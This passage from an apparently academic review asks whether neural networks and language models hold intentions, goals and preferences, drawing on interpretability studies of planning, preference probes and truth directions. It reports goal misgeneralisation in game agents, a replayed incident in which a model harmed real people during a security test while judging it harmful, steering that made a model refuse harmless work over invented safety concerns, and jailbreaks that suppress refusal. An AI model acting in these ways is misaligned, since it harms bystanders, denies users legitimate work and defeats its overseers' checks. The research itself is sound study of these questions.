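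The network formed these plans before acting and improved them if it had extra time to compute. When Bush and colleagues altered the activations to encode a different route, the player tended to follow it. In the same year, Taufeeque and colleagues traced how a Sokoban network builds its plans. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can replace it.

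Ward's test gives different results for different parts of a plan. An activation that leads the player to step left from a certain square is close to a trigger, because there is only one way to take that step. An activation for pushing a box left is more flexible, because the player must first reach the right-hand side of the box, by a route that depends on the walls and the player's position. This activation therefore represents the push, provided that it leads the player there by different routes.

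Getting the boxes onto their targets is a more plausible goal than any single push, and the network pursues it flexibly, replacing plans that fail. But this flexibility is a property of the whole planning process. The targets are visible in every picture the network receives, so it doesn't need a separate state to represent the solved puzzle.

A Sokoban plan can also go wrong in two ways, as human intentions can. The player may not make the planned moves, which makes the plan a bad forecast. Or the player may make exactly those moves and leave a box stuck in a corner, so the forecast was right but the plan didn't solve the puzzle.

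### Intention-like states in language models

The philosopher Iwan Williams has asked whether language models have anything like intentions, and he discusses his answer in *Iwan Williams*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. He uses five marks of intention, drawing heavily on the philosopher Michael Bratman.

| Mark | What it means for a person planning a holiday |
|---|---|
| Directive function | The intention works to bring the holiday about |
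| Distance in time | She can form it months ahead |
| Abstraction | It can leave the hotel and the dates open |
| Commitment | It settles on one destination and resists being reopened without good reason |
| Planning | It leads her to buy tickets and rules out a conflicting trip |

Function vectors are his first candidates. If a prompt contains pairs such as "arrive: depart" and "small: big", a language model will usually complete "common:" with "rare". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues used the model's activations to extract a vector that represents the task. When they added this vector while the model was processing a word in a new context with no examples, the model gave that word's opposite.

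They also added and subtracted these vectors. Suppose a list of countries begins with Italy and ends with France. One vector makes the model copy the first country, another makes it copy the last, and a third makes it name the first country's capital. Adding the second and third and subtracting the first should give a vector that makes the model name the last country's capital, "Paris". Where this works, it is a good example of the specific contribution that Ward requires, because a definite change in the vector produces a definite change in the task.

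The vector for opposites also seems flexible, since it produces "rare" after one word and "down" after another. But Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that a concept's function vector from open-ended questions is nearly orthogonal to its function vector from multiple-choice questions, meaning that the two point in almost unrelated directions. A person who intends to give the opposite of a word can say it or tick a box. A function vector may instead be tied to one format, which would make it flexible about words but closer to a trigger for one way of answering. Opiełka and colleagues also identified other vectors that represent concepts more stably across formats.

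Williams's second candidates come from research at Anthropic on how its model Claude writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line. It made the model more likely to end the second line with that word and affected the words leading up to it. Suppressing the representation made "rabbit" an unlikely ending.

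Such a state does well on Ward's test if the model can reach the same rhyme through different sentences. *What's the Plan?* (Maar and colleagues, 2026) found that steering a model at the end of the first line could change the rhyme and the words leading up to it, even in models with only 1 billion parameters. Steering could also change a model's answer to a question and the words before that answer. For example, if the planned answer is "elephant", the model has to write "an" before it, so an earlier word depends on a later one. The paper tested this with 500 questions that had 20 possible nouns as answers, and with 1,050 lines of verse from 10 rhyme families.

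Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a less generous conclusion. In three families of models, they could read information about the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line, and the signal was stronger in larger models. They then replaced activations to see which models depended on this information, and only one did, Gemma-3-27B. The two results may be compatible. Steering can show that a model is able to follow a planned rhyme that researchers have put there, while replacing the model's own activations is a better test of whether it normally relies on one. (Both methods need controls, which a later section takes up.)

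Williams's verdict on the five marks is mixed. He finds fairly strong evidence of distance in time and abstraction, and of planning in the rhyming case. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that the states he considers can concern words at least ten tokens ahead. Directive function is harder to assess, partly because it depends on what "function" means. If a state's function is just its causal role, the "rabbit" state has the function of producing that word. If a state's function is the effect that explains why it persisted through training, the answer depends on how the model was trained. A model trained only to predict existing text never wrote anything during training, so its states can't have persisted because they guided its writing well.

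Even in a finished chatbot, a state's role can change from one moment to the next. Williams points out that a model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word. A function vector active during this stage isn't yet producing output and may only describe the text so far. The same vector could become directive once the model starts writing.

The evidence for commitment is the weakest. A person can want to visit both Denmark and Thailand, but it would be irrational to intend to spend the same week in both. At the end of the line about the carrot, representations of "rabbit", "habit" and other possible endings were active together, and all of them seemed to influence what followed. The model then chose its last word by sampling from a probability distribution, so in ten runs it might end with "rabbit" seven times and with something else three times.

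Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a fallback in mind and carry out their first plan in a way that leaves the fallback open. This is a fair answer to the point that several endings are active together, but it doesn't address the sampling. Someone with a fallback turns to it when her first plan fails, while the model may end the line with "habit" even when nothing has gone wrong with "rabbit". The "rabbit" state is therefore more like a strong inclination than a decision.

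### A wrong goal or a mistaken one

Researchers have paid most attention to goals that go wrong. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels of the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their skills in the new levels but used them to reach the wrong place. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin.

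Three different things could be happening inside such an agent, so we cannot assume that it is mistaken about its goal. The network might pursue coins and mistake the wall at the end for one. It might represent the end of the level accurately and aim for that. Or it might have no goal, only a habit of running right. Two experiments would help distinguish these possibilities if researchers can find an internal state that tracks coins in ordinary levels.

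| Reading | The coin-tracking state | A level whose end is to the left |
|---|---|---|
| It pursues coins but misidentifies them | Responds to the end wall and misses the real coin | The agent goes left |
| It aims for the end of the level | Responds to the real coin but doesn't affect the route | The agent goes left |
| It has a habit of running right | May respond to the coin but doesn't affect the route | The agent goes right |

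The first reading attributes a false representation to the network. On the second, the network isn't mistaken about the level, but it fails to match what its designers wanted, which may or may not count as an error. The training history can't determine which goal the agent ought to have, because reaching the end also meant reaching the coin in all 100,000 levels. On the third reading, Ward's test detects only a trigger.

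Langosco and colleagues also found that the critic and the policy had generalised differently. The critic gave high values to reaching the wall at the end of a level, while the policy tended to keep moving right. The critic's prediction was clearly wrong when the wall had no coin beside it, because no reward would come. The policy makes no such prediction, so the critic's error doesn't show that the policy was inaccurate too.

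Researchers can look directly for a language model's representation of its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a model that had to reach a goal on a grid. Probes of its activations recovered a rough map that placed the model and the goal near their true positions. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, and inaccuracies in the map could account for a substantial share of its apparent failures. In those cases, the model seems to have pursued the right goal using an incorrect location for it.

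### Values in the way possibilities are divided

These studies all look for a state that represents a goal. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some of a person's values may not be in any such state. Her example is Masha, who grew up following Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, and she feels nothing when she does. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than, say, "spicy or mild?", and the question affects what she eats. Aronowitz thinks Masha still partly values her old way of life, because its values survive in how she divides up her options.

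In reinforcement learning, this division is called the state space, and it determines which situations and actions can have different values at all. For an agent that someone designs from scratch, the best division follows from the reward. Aronowitz uses a formula for the value of a simplified picture c of the world:

value of c = U(π_c) − C(c)

U(π_c) is how well the agent does when it follows the best plan it can make with the picture c, and C(c) is how much computation using that picture takes. A machine that trims a hedge maze needs to represent the height of the hedges, while one that finds its way through the maze needs only a floor plan. An engineer could guess from the two pictures which machine used each. But the pictures only reflect rewards the designer already chose, so they aren't a further source of value.

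People's divisions also have other sources, such as language. French speakers, whose language tends to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, are more likely than German speakers to see a new event beginning at that point. Aronowitz argues that such divisions are part of what someone values when they carry information about what she cares about and can't be derived from her present rewards. She knows of no experiment that looks for past values in people's present divisions, so Masha's case rests on more general evidence that memories are slow to update. A critic could also say that Masha has only kept a habit of thought, and that its influence on her lunch doesn't make it a value, since a menu that happened to list meat and dairy dishes on separate pages would influence her lunch too.

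Aronowitz's argument is about people and agents like them, but a language model trained by reinforcement learning might meet the same conditions, since it learns many of its distinctions from text before it receives any reward. For example, a model that handles complaints and sorts them by how angry the customer sounds might give quick refunds to angry customers and slow ones to polite customers with stronger claims, even though no state inside it ranks politeness as bad. Researchers who looked for such a state to steer would not find one, and would have to examine which differences between complaints the model tracks and which it ignores.

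Values of this sort would affect behaviour without being true or false. Another of Aronowitz's characters, Hamza, always chooses whatever he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he divides them into single-pane and double-pane and picks double-pane, which is slightly safer for birds on average. He classifies every window correctly but still buys the wrong ones, because he doesn't think to sort them by coating, which he knows matters much more.

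## Preference directions in language models

Given a choice between two tasks, a language model tends to choose some kinds of task more often than others. Researchers can use many such choices to place tasks on a scale of preference. They can then use probes to look for a direction in the model's activations that matches the scale, and steering to test whether that direction affects what the model chooses.

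### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers drew the pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options. They then assigned each outcome a utility that varies randomly from one choice to the next, with an average of μ and a variance of σ². The probability that a model picks x over y is

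P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. Fitting the utilities means finding the averages and variances that best match the observed choices.

Suppose a model picks writing a poem over summarising a report 84% of the time, and picks the summary over sorting a spreadsheet 69% of the time. If every task has a variance of 0.5, the square root of two tasks' summed variances is 1. Since Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(0.5) is 0.69, the poem's utility is 1 above the summary's, and the summary's is 0.5 above the spreadsheet's. The poem's utility is therefore 1.5 above the spreadsheet's, so the model should pick the poem over the spreadsheet 93% of the time, although nobody has tested that pair. If it usually picked the spreadsheet instead, its preferences would be circular, and no set of utilities could fit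 them.

Fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular in the largest models, and the fitted utilities predicted new choices better in larger models than in smaller ones. The utilities also predicted some answers that weren't forced choices. For example, when asked which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also predicted the utilities from the models' activations with linear probes.

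Some conclusions from these utilities depend heavily on how the utilities were fitted. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although the model may deny this preference if asked directly. They assumed that saving N lives has utility a ln N + b, and fitted a and b separately for each country. If a is 1 for both countries, a difference of only 2.3 in b makes one life in one country worth ten in the other, so a fairly small error in the utilities can greatly change the exchange rate.

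Gilg and colleagues cite a warning by Khan and colleagues that the format of the questions substantially affects what they measure. If a model always answers "A", averaging over both orders of the options makes it look indifferent between every pair of outcomes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) therefore sets conditions that a model's choices must meet before they count as stable revealed preferences. For example, the model should put all its probability on the options offered, and if it is indifferent between two options, it should give each label half, whichever option comes first. The design of a language model doesn't guarantee that its choices will meet these conditions. A forced choice can also hide a model's preference for refusing both options.

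### A direction that predicts choices

Gilg and colleagues fitted utilities to the choices two language models made between tasks. The models were Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's larger Qwen-3.5-122B. The tasks were 6,000 requests from five public sources, including everyday questions to ChatGPT, competition mathematics, harmful requests and requests that put values in conflict.

The researchers trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activations just before the model starts to answer. On tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions had a correlation of 0.874 with the fitted utilities for Gemma and 0.946 for Qwen, at the layers where the researchers later compared steering.

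A probe could predict many of a model's choices just by recognising what a task is about. If a model likes writing stories and dislikes harmful requests, for example, detecting stories and harm is enough. To test this, Gilg and colleagues trained a similar probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns text into a list of numbers. This baseline predicted the utilities less well for both models, and the difference grew on topics missing from the training data. At the end of the user's message, however, the baseline separated harmful from benign requests better than the preference probe did.

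Better evidence comes from keeping the task fixed and changing what the model prefers. The researchers gave the models a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence so that the character was either fascinated by TED talks on AI or found them painfully dull. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 such comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

In another test, they told the model that it loved cheese but found mathematics tedious, then offered it a mathematics problem about cheese, without specifying which preference should take priority. Across 48 such conditions, changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.88 with changes in the model's choices. The probe therefore seems to detect how the model resolves the conflict, which neither the task nor the instructions determine.

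The most striking change came from a persona, a character that a prompt tells the model to play. Gilg and colleagues used about 500 harmful requests, each with a benign rewrite. For the ordinary assistant, the benign versions scored higher. They then told the model it was Damien Kross, who takes pleasure in cruelty. When they read Gemma's activations at the end of a reply they had written for it, the harmful versions scored higher. The text encoder did not show this reversal.

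The reversal was clean only in that setting. At the end of the user's message, and at both places on Qwen, the gap between harmful and benign requests shrank towards zero but didn't reverse. (The same probe also separates true statements from false ones, which the next section takes up.)

### Steering the choice

The researchers tested whether the direction affects choices by adding it to Gemma's activations for the words of one task and subtracting it for the words of the other. Across 150 pairs of tasks, the probability that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 1% at the most negative setting to about 99% at the most positive. The researchers chose the strongest setting after seeing the results, so the exact range is exploratory, but that choice is very unlikely to explain so large an effect.

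Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, almost all of that effect came from making Gemma less likely to choose the steered task, rather than more likely.

Steering also changed how Gemma responded to open-ended requests. Its stated willingness ranged from 0 to 12, beyond both ends of the 1 to 10 scale. At the negative end of the steering range, it refused harmless requests, citing invented safety concerns. It also turned down work as beneath it at the positive end, so the direction doesn't simply make the model more obedient.

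Steering worked best between layers 17 and 26. To test later layers, Gilg and colleagues ran the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the activations from the end of that prompt into the original one. Copying them at every layer flipped the choice in 56.9% of cases. Copying them at any single layer from 28 to 34 flipped more than half of the choices, but copying them at layer 35 flipped almost none. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma first evaluates the tasks and then stores a choice for later layers to use. The stored choice seems to be partly a position, such as "the second task", because the copied activations sometimes flipped the choice even between two unrelated tasks. If this is right, the evaluation affects action through an intermediate state, as valence does on Carruthers's account.

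Gemma's choices don't seem to require the direction, however. Removing it from the activations left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged, while removing a random direction left 75% to 96% unchanged. The simplest explanation is that Gemma computes its choices using many directions, so removing this one changes few of them. A new probe trained after the removal could still predict preferences on familiar topics, though not on new ones. The steering result therefore shows that moving the activations along this direction can control a choice, but not that Gemma's choices usually depend on it without steering.

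### Other personas and a larger model

If each persona has its own preferences, a model might use the same internal state for all personas or a separate one for each. Gilg and colleagues compared the ordinary assistant with six prompted personas: a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, the evil persona, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences.

For every pairing, a probe trained on one persona predicted the other's preferences better than assuming that the two personas liked the same things, with an average correlation of about 0.44. But among pairs that left out the assistant, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the persona the probe was trained on, and at only 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing. Much of the probe's output therefore still reflects the original persona's preferences. Training a probe on four personas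 instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.71.

Steering transferred more completely, as the direction found in the assistant controlled choices under every prompted persona and could make the evil persona choose helpful tasks. When the researchers asked the evil persona to reflect on itself, steering raised its average evilness rating from 3.14 to 4.9, while the assistant's rating stayed near the bottom of the scale. The direction therefore doesn't represent evil or helpfulness as such, and it may strengthen whatever character the model is playing.

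In the October 2026 version of their paper, Gilg and colleagues claim only that some preference information transfers across prompted personas, which is less than they claimed in earlier versions. One reason for caution is an experiment in which they trained Qwen to be a sadist, so that the persona was in its weights as well as its prompt. The probe trained on the ordinary assistant correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the probe trained on the sadist correlated at 0.05 with the assistant's. Each probe worked well on its own persona, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.71 respectively.

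Training a persona into the weights doesn't always prevent transfer. On a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, the assistant's probe did better than the baseline for all eleven personas that other researchers had trained into its weights. Qwen may differ because it is larger, since smaller models might have to share states between personas that larger models can keep separate. The sadist might also be an unusually hard case.

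Steering also failed on Qwen, changing the probability of choosing a task by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma. This was despite the probe predicting Qwen's preferences slightly better than Gemma's. Pushing up to forty times harder didn't clearly help. However, this was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and steering along a single direction tends to be weaker in models that, like Qwen, send each token through only some of their parts. Qwen may still have a state that controls its choices, but we can't assume that the direction found by the probe is such a state.

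### What the direction could be accurate about

The correlations measure how accurately the probe reads a model's preferences, not whether the state it reads is itself accurate.

Suppose the model gives a high score to writing a threatening letter when it has the evil persona. The score accurately predicts what the model will choose, because this persona prefers such tasks, but it is badly wrong as an estimate of how good it would be to write the letter. The clean reversal on Gemma favours interpreting the score as a prediction of choice, since giving the model a different persona doesn't make the letter any better. The partial changes elsewhere are harder to interpret, because the state may mix the persona's preferences with the assistant's, or it may respond partly to how harmful the task is.

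If the score is a prediction of the model's choice, it also helps cause that choice. When the researchers raised a task's score in Gemma, the model usually went on to choose that task, which made the raised score accurate. In this respect the score resembles an intention or one of DQN's value estimates. The score can still be wrong if something else determines the choice, which could easily happen if Gemma has other ways of choosing.

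The score could instead be an estimate of how well a task suits the persona's tastes. Suppose the mathematician persona chooses a task that looks like an elegant proof but turns out to be pages of arithmetic. A high score would have predicted the choice correctly but overestimated how well the task suited the persona. One could test this by giving the model a task with a misleading description and then revealing what it involves. The cheese and biography experiments changed the model's preferences, whereas this one would change only its beliefs about the task. If the score changed in the right direction, it would be responding to facts as an estimate should. That still wouldn't settle whether it estimates suitability or predicts choice, because learning the facts would probably change the model's choice too.

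Gilg and colleagues call the direction evaluative because it predicts preferences, changes when they change and, in Gemma, controls choices. These criteria don't require the model to represent anything as good, so they fit Tenenbaum's view that goodness belongs to the attitude of desire.

The study answers only one of the three questions in the background section, whether the state drives behaviour, and only for Gemma. It leaves open whether the state has correctness conditions, and therefore whether a single state can be accurate or inaccurate and also drive behaviour.

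### When judgement and action come apart

A model's choices can also differ from its judgements. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's simulated replay of an incident in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 targeted people unconnected to the security test it was taking. As the researchers added evidence that the target was a real person, the model more often said, when asked directly, that going ahead would do harm, but it went ahead just as often. Six of the seven models they tested showed this kind of gap.

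The gap resembles the case of Sally, who knows she has good reasons to stop smoking but keeps smoking. However, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 separately from the task. During the task, it often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its target was simulated. It may therefore have had one belief when answering questions and another when acting. If so, the replay doesn't show that a belief about harm failed to motivate it.

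In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used four kinds of medical problem to test whether models' choices fit any consistent objective. A model first estimated the probability that a patient had a certain condition, and separately decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers needed both answers because a doctor may diagnose an illness they think is likely, or one they think is unlikely but are afraid of missing.

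Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of illness is p, the average penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing it and 4p for ruling it out. The best policy is to rule it out when p is below 12.5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between. We can infer the relative penalties a model is acting on from the probabilities at which it switches between decisions. Yamin and colleagues estimated these penalties with a formula that allows for some random choices, then counted how often a model's decision was the best one given its own probabilities and the estimated penalties. They repeated the count with the penalties that the models reported when asked.

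| Model | Match with reported costs | Match with fitted costs | Match with refitted costs after adding its own probability to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models' decisions fit a consistent objective fairly well, but it often differed from the one they described. Some of this consistency may be weak evidence that the models were pursuing an objective, because in some settings they almost always deferred. An objective that barely penalises deferring fits that behaviour very well, but so does a habit of deferring whatever the evidence.

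The last column shows that decisions became more consistent when the prompt included a probability the model had already given. But the fitted costs also changed, and the models acted as if deferring were worse than before. A reminder of what it already believes gives an ideal decision-maker no reason to change its preferences.

Telling the models the true probabilities had a similar effect. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much this would improve the models' decisions if it corrected their beliefs but left their costs unchanged. The correlation between the predicted and actual improvements was −0.26, but rose to 0.75 when the predictions also allowed for the change in the fitted costs.

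They also told the models which costs to use. The fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, though often by too little or too much, and sometimes they moved in the wrong direction. Predictions based on the costs each model actually adopted, with its beliefs held fixed, had a correlation of 0.91 with the changes in performance. Instructions about costs therefore acted much as a change in preferences should, while information about probabilities seemed to change both beliefs and preferences.

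This fits poorly with a simple Humean picture in which a model has fixed preferences and separate beliefs that new information can correct. But it isn't evidence of besires, because seeing a probability may have led the models to calculate the best decision instead of playing safe. That could happen whether belief and preference are one internal state or two.

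## Whether language models represent the good and the true on one axis

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue that language models use a single internal scale both for what they accept as true and for what they favour. They call it the valence-assent axis, where valence is how good or bad something seems and assent is acceptance of a claim. If they are right, this scale would be the nearest thing in a network to a besire.

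### One direction for several verdicts

Lu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option". In one format the model answered A for support or B for oppose, and in the other it gave a rating from 0 to 9. For each layer, they took the activations at the end of the prompt and found the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. They used 134 statements for this step, chosen to roughly balance support and opposition.

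The directions from the two formats were most similar at layer 28 of 48. There, the first principal component explained 26.3% of the variation in the activations, and a statement's position along it correlated with the model's decision at 0.892. No other component had a correlation above 0.3.

The researchers also derived a valence axis and a truth axis in the same way. For valence, the model classified words such as "gain" and "loss" as positive or negative. For truth, it classified claims such as "'a' comes before 'b'" as right or wrong. Positions on the original axis correlated at 0.964 with positions on the valence axis and at 0.995 with positions on the truth axis.

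Steering along the original axis changed the model's ratings of value statements. It also changed whether the model called news headlines positive or negative, although the axis came only from opinions. Both effects appeared in all eight models tested, which came from four families and had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters.

Steering affected the model's arguments as well as its answers. Lu and colleagues asked the model questions with known answers, had it explain its reasoning before answering, and steered it towards the wrong answer. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it reasoned that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, it emphasised their differences when steered towards "no" and their shared classification when steered towards "yes". In all eight models, stronger steering towards the wrong answer to a factual question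 produced more arguments that were consistent but had false premises.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis makes the model reason toward a conclusion it has already settled on. The toad example fits this well, but the "ice" example has a simpler explanation. Steering was active while the model wrote its reasoning, and "i comes before h" is itself a claim to accept or reject, so steering may have made the model accept this false step without first settling on a conclusion. In other cases the model reasoned correctly and then gave an answer that contradicted its reasoning.

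### How close the axes are

The correlations of 0.964 and 0.995 compare positions along the axes. When Lu and colleagues compared the axes themselves, the correlations were only 0.556 for valence and 0.640 for truth.

A two-dimensional example shows how both results can hold. Suppose activations for "right" answers cluster 10 units to the east and those for "wrong" answers 10 units to the west, with a scatter of 1 unit in every direction. A direction pointing east and one 53 degrees away from it have a cosine similarity of 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet activations' positions along the two directions have a correlation of 0.99, because both positions depend mainly on which cluster the activation is in. The near-perfect correlations therefore show that both axes separate the model's answers, but not that they are the same axis.

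A similarity of about 0.6 is less surprising than it would be if activations varied along all of a model's thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that activations just before a model replies vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. At that size, chance produces a similarity above 0.42 one time in twenty in Qwen2.5-7B, and above 0.51 in Llama-3.1-8B. Lu and colleagues' axis had a similarity of 0.684 with valence and 0.660 with truth in the same Qwen model, and 0.555 and 0.382 in the Llama model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and layers, but it suggests that the overlap is real in Qwen and that the overlap with truth in Llama could be chance.

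### Goodness, truth or saying yes

All of these tasks required the model to approve or reject something, so the axis might encode a general readiness to approve rather than goodness or truth.

Gemma-2-9B's answers to the alphabet questions seem to support the approval reading. It got 51% right, about what guessing would give. A claim it called "right" almost always scored higher on the axis than one it called "wrong", but a true claim scored higher than a false one only 71% of the time. However, a state that represents the model's beliefs should also follow its mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B's results are harder to explain under the approval reading. It got 78% right, and its scores separated true claims from false ones (99.9%) better than they separated claims it called "right" from those it called "wrong" (93.8%). In that model, the axis seems to carry information about truth that the answers didn't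 fully reflect.

In the controls, the axis also worked with letters and numerical ratings, so it isn't just a tendency to produce the word "yes". But the first letter and the higher numbers always stood for the favourable verdict. Steering also changed the model's choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" without affecting neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana". This rules out a general push towards one position or an arbitrary word, but not a readiness to approve, because "correct" is a word of approval. Pairs such as "gain" and "loss" would be a better test, but the reported effect combines all the pairs of positive and negative words.

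Other studies show why the distinction matters. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a direction meant to capture excessive agreement with users and found that it captured agreement in general. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models answering in English leaned towards "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing, so a tendency to say a particular word can differ from a tendency to agree.

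A control that reverses the question and includes bad news would settle which reading is correct. The table shows the score expected under each reading.

| Question | Correct answer | Goodness | Truth of the claim | Readiness to say yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that vaccines save lives? | Yes | High | High | High |
| Is it false that vaccines save lives? | No | High | High | Low |
| Is it true that floods kill people? | Yes | Low | High | High |
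| Is it false that floods kill people? | No | Low | High | Low |

Lu and colleagues' prompts don't reverse the question in this way. If goodness and truth shared one axis, the claim about floods would get a middling score, and models would accept bad news less readily than good news.

Models can represent truth in a way that holds for negated statements, at least in some layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple statements without "not" reversed true and false on statements containing "not" in layers 4 to 10, but worked on them in middle layers. In *Social Priors* (2026), a direction fitted in Qwen3-32B to separate truth from the presence of a negation ranked every true statement above every false one, both among affirmative statements and among negated ones.

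### True statements on a preference probe

Gilg and colleagues trained their probe only on which tasks a model chose, but it also separates true statements from false ones. They tested it on 500 of each, all about facts the models reliably knew, and either asked the model to say the statement or wrote it into the model's reply. The average scores for true and false statements differed by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves, a random true statement scores higher than a random false one about 91% of the time on Gemma and 82% on Qwen.

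The probe may be scoring how much the model favours making each statement, since making a statement is a task and a model trained to be honest presumably prefers to say true things. The result therefore need not mean that the models represent truth as a kind of goodness. The text-encoder baseline separated the statements about as well, so the result doesn't require anything specific to the model's own preferences.

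When the researchers told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, the difference changed from 1.9 to −1.84, although the facts were the same. We would expect this if the score measures what the character favours saying. But the text encoder's scores also reversed under an instruction to lie, so this is weaker evidence than the evil persona's reversal on harmful requests.

Probes trained on truth itself give different results. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that an invisible aether transmits light waves. Prompting changed what the model said but had little effect on its representation of truth. A direction separating falsehoods the figure would have believed from those he would have rejected was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine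 similarity −0.003). In this case, the model represented what its character would endorse separately from what was true.

Training can link truth and value more closely. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied models that had become broadly malicious after training on bad medical advice. In the Llama version, the probe's scores for false statements that denied atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators moved 28% of the way from the average for falsehoods to the average for truths. Its scores for neutral falsehoods hardly changed. The training may have changed what the model believed about these subjects, or the probe may partly measure how readily the model asserts such statements.

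### Harm, refusal and other judgements

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a reversed-question test for harm. They found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses it. Steering a harmless request along either direction could make a model refuse. The researchers then added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?", which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly".

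A rejection axis can't explain this, because the same steering led to a refusal in one case and a yes in the other. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This result is less informative because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, that direction may simply produce words of refusal, such as "No".

The harmfulness direction is arguably a better candidate for a double state than the valence-assent axis. It can be wrong about a request, and changing it changes what the model does. However, some jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high. The judgement can therefore occur without its usual effect on action, so by Zangwill's condition the two together are not a besire.

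Disapproving of an action also differs from refusing a request. Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions for these two decisions at the same token and found cosine similarities of 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen, none higher than chance could produce. If all verdicts used one approval axis, the directions should have been much more similar.

Language models' representations of some judgements overlap. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) found that the direction for judging an argument valid had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64 with the direction for judging a statement true. Steering along the truth direction could change a model's judgement of validity. But the cosine similarity between the validity and harmlessness directions was between −0.12 and −0.17. Qwen2.5-32B, one of the two models behind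 these figures, is also among the eight in which Lu and colleagues report a common axis.

Different kinds of goodness can also overlap in a model, though one may influence the other more than the reverse. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, asked models to rate sentences for morality and grammar on a scale from −10 to 10. Qwen2.5-7B rated the grammar of two grammatical sentences, giving −3.77 to one about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to one about funding clean water. Reversing the activations along the moral direction made its grammar ratings more accurate, so moral information had been interfering with them. Bad grammar had no comparable effect on its moral ratings, though it should have if the model used a single scale for all kinds of goodness.

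How much overlap researchers find also depends on the layer. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared a model's agreement with a user's correct sum to its agreement with a wrong one when it could give the right answer. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for these two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers, with a similarity of about 0.99, but nearly perpendicular by layer 25, with a similarity of about 0.07. They became more similar again from layer 30. The valence-assent axis may similarly reflect a stage at which separate judgements lead to the same kind of answer.

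Language models may not represent truth along a single direction. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that directions for correct answers to three sets of questions were nearly perpendicular to one another in Qwen and Llama.

### Emotion concepts

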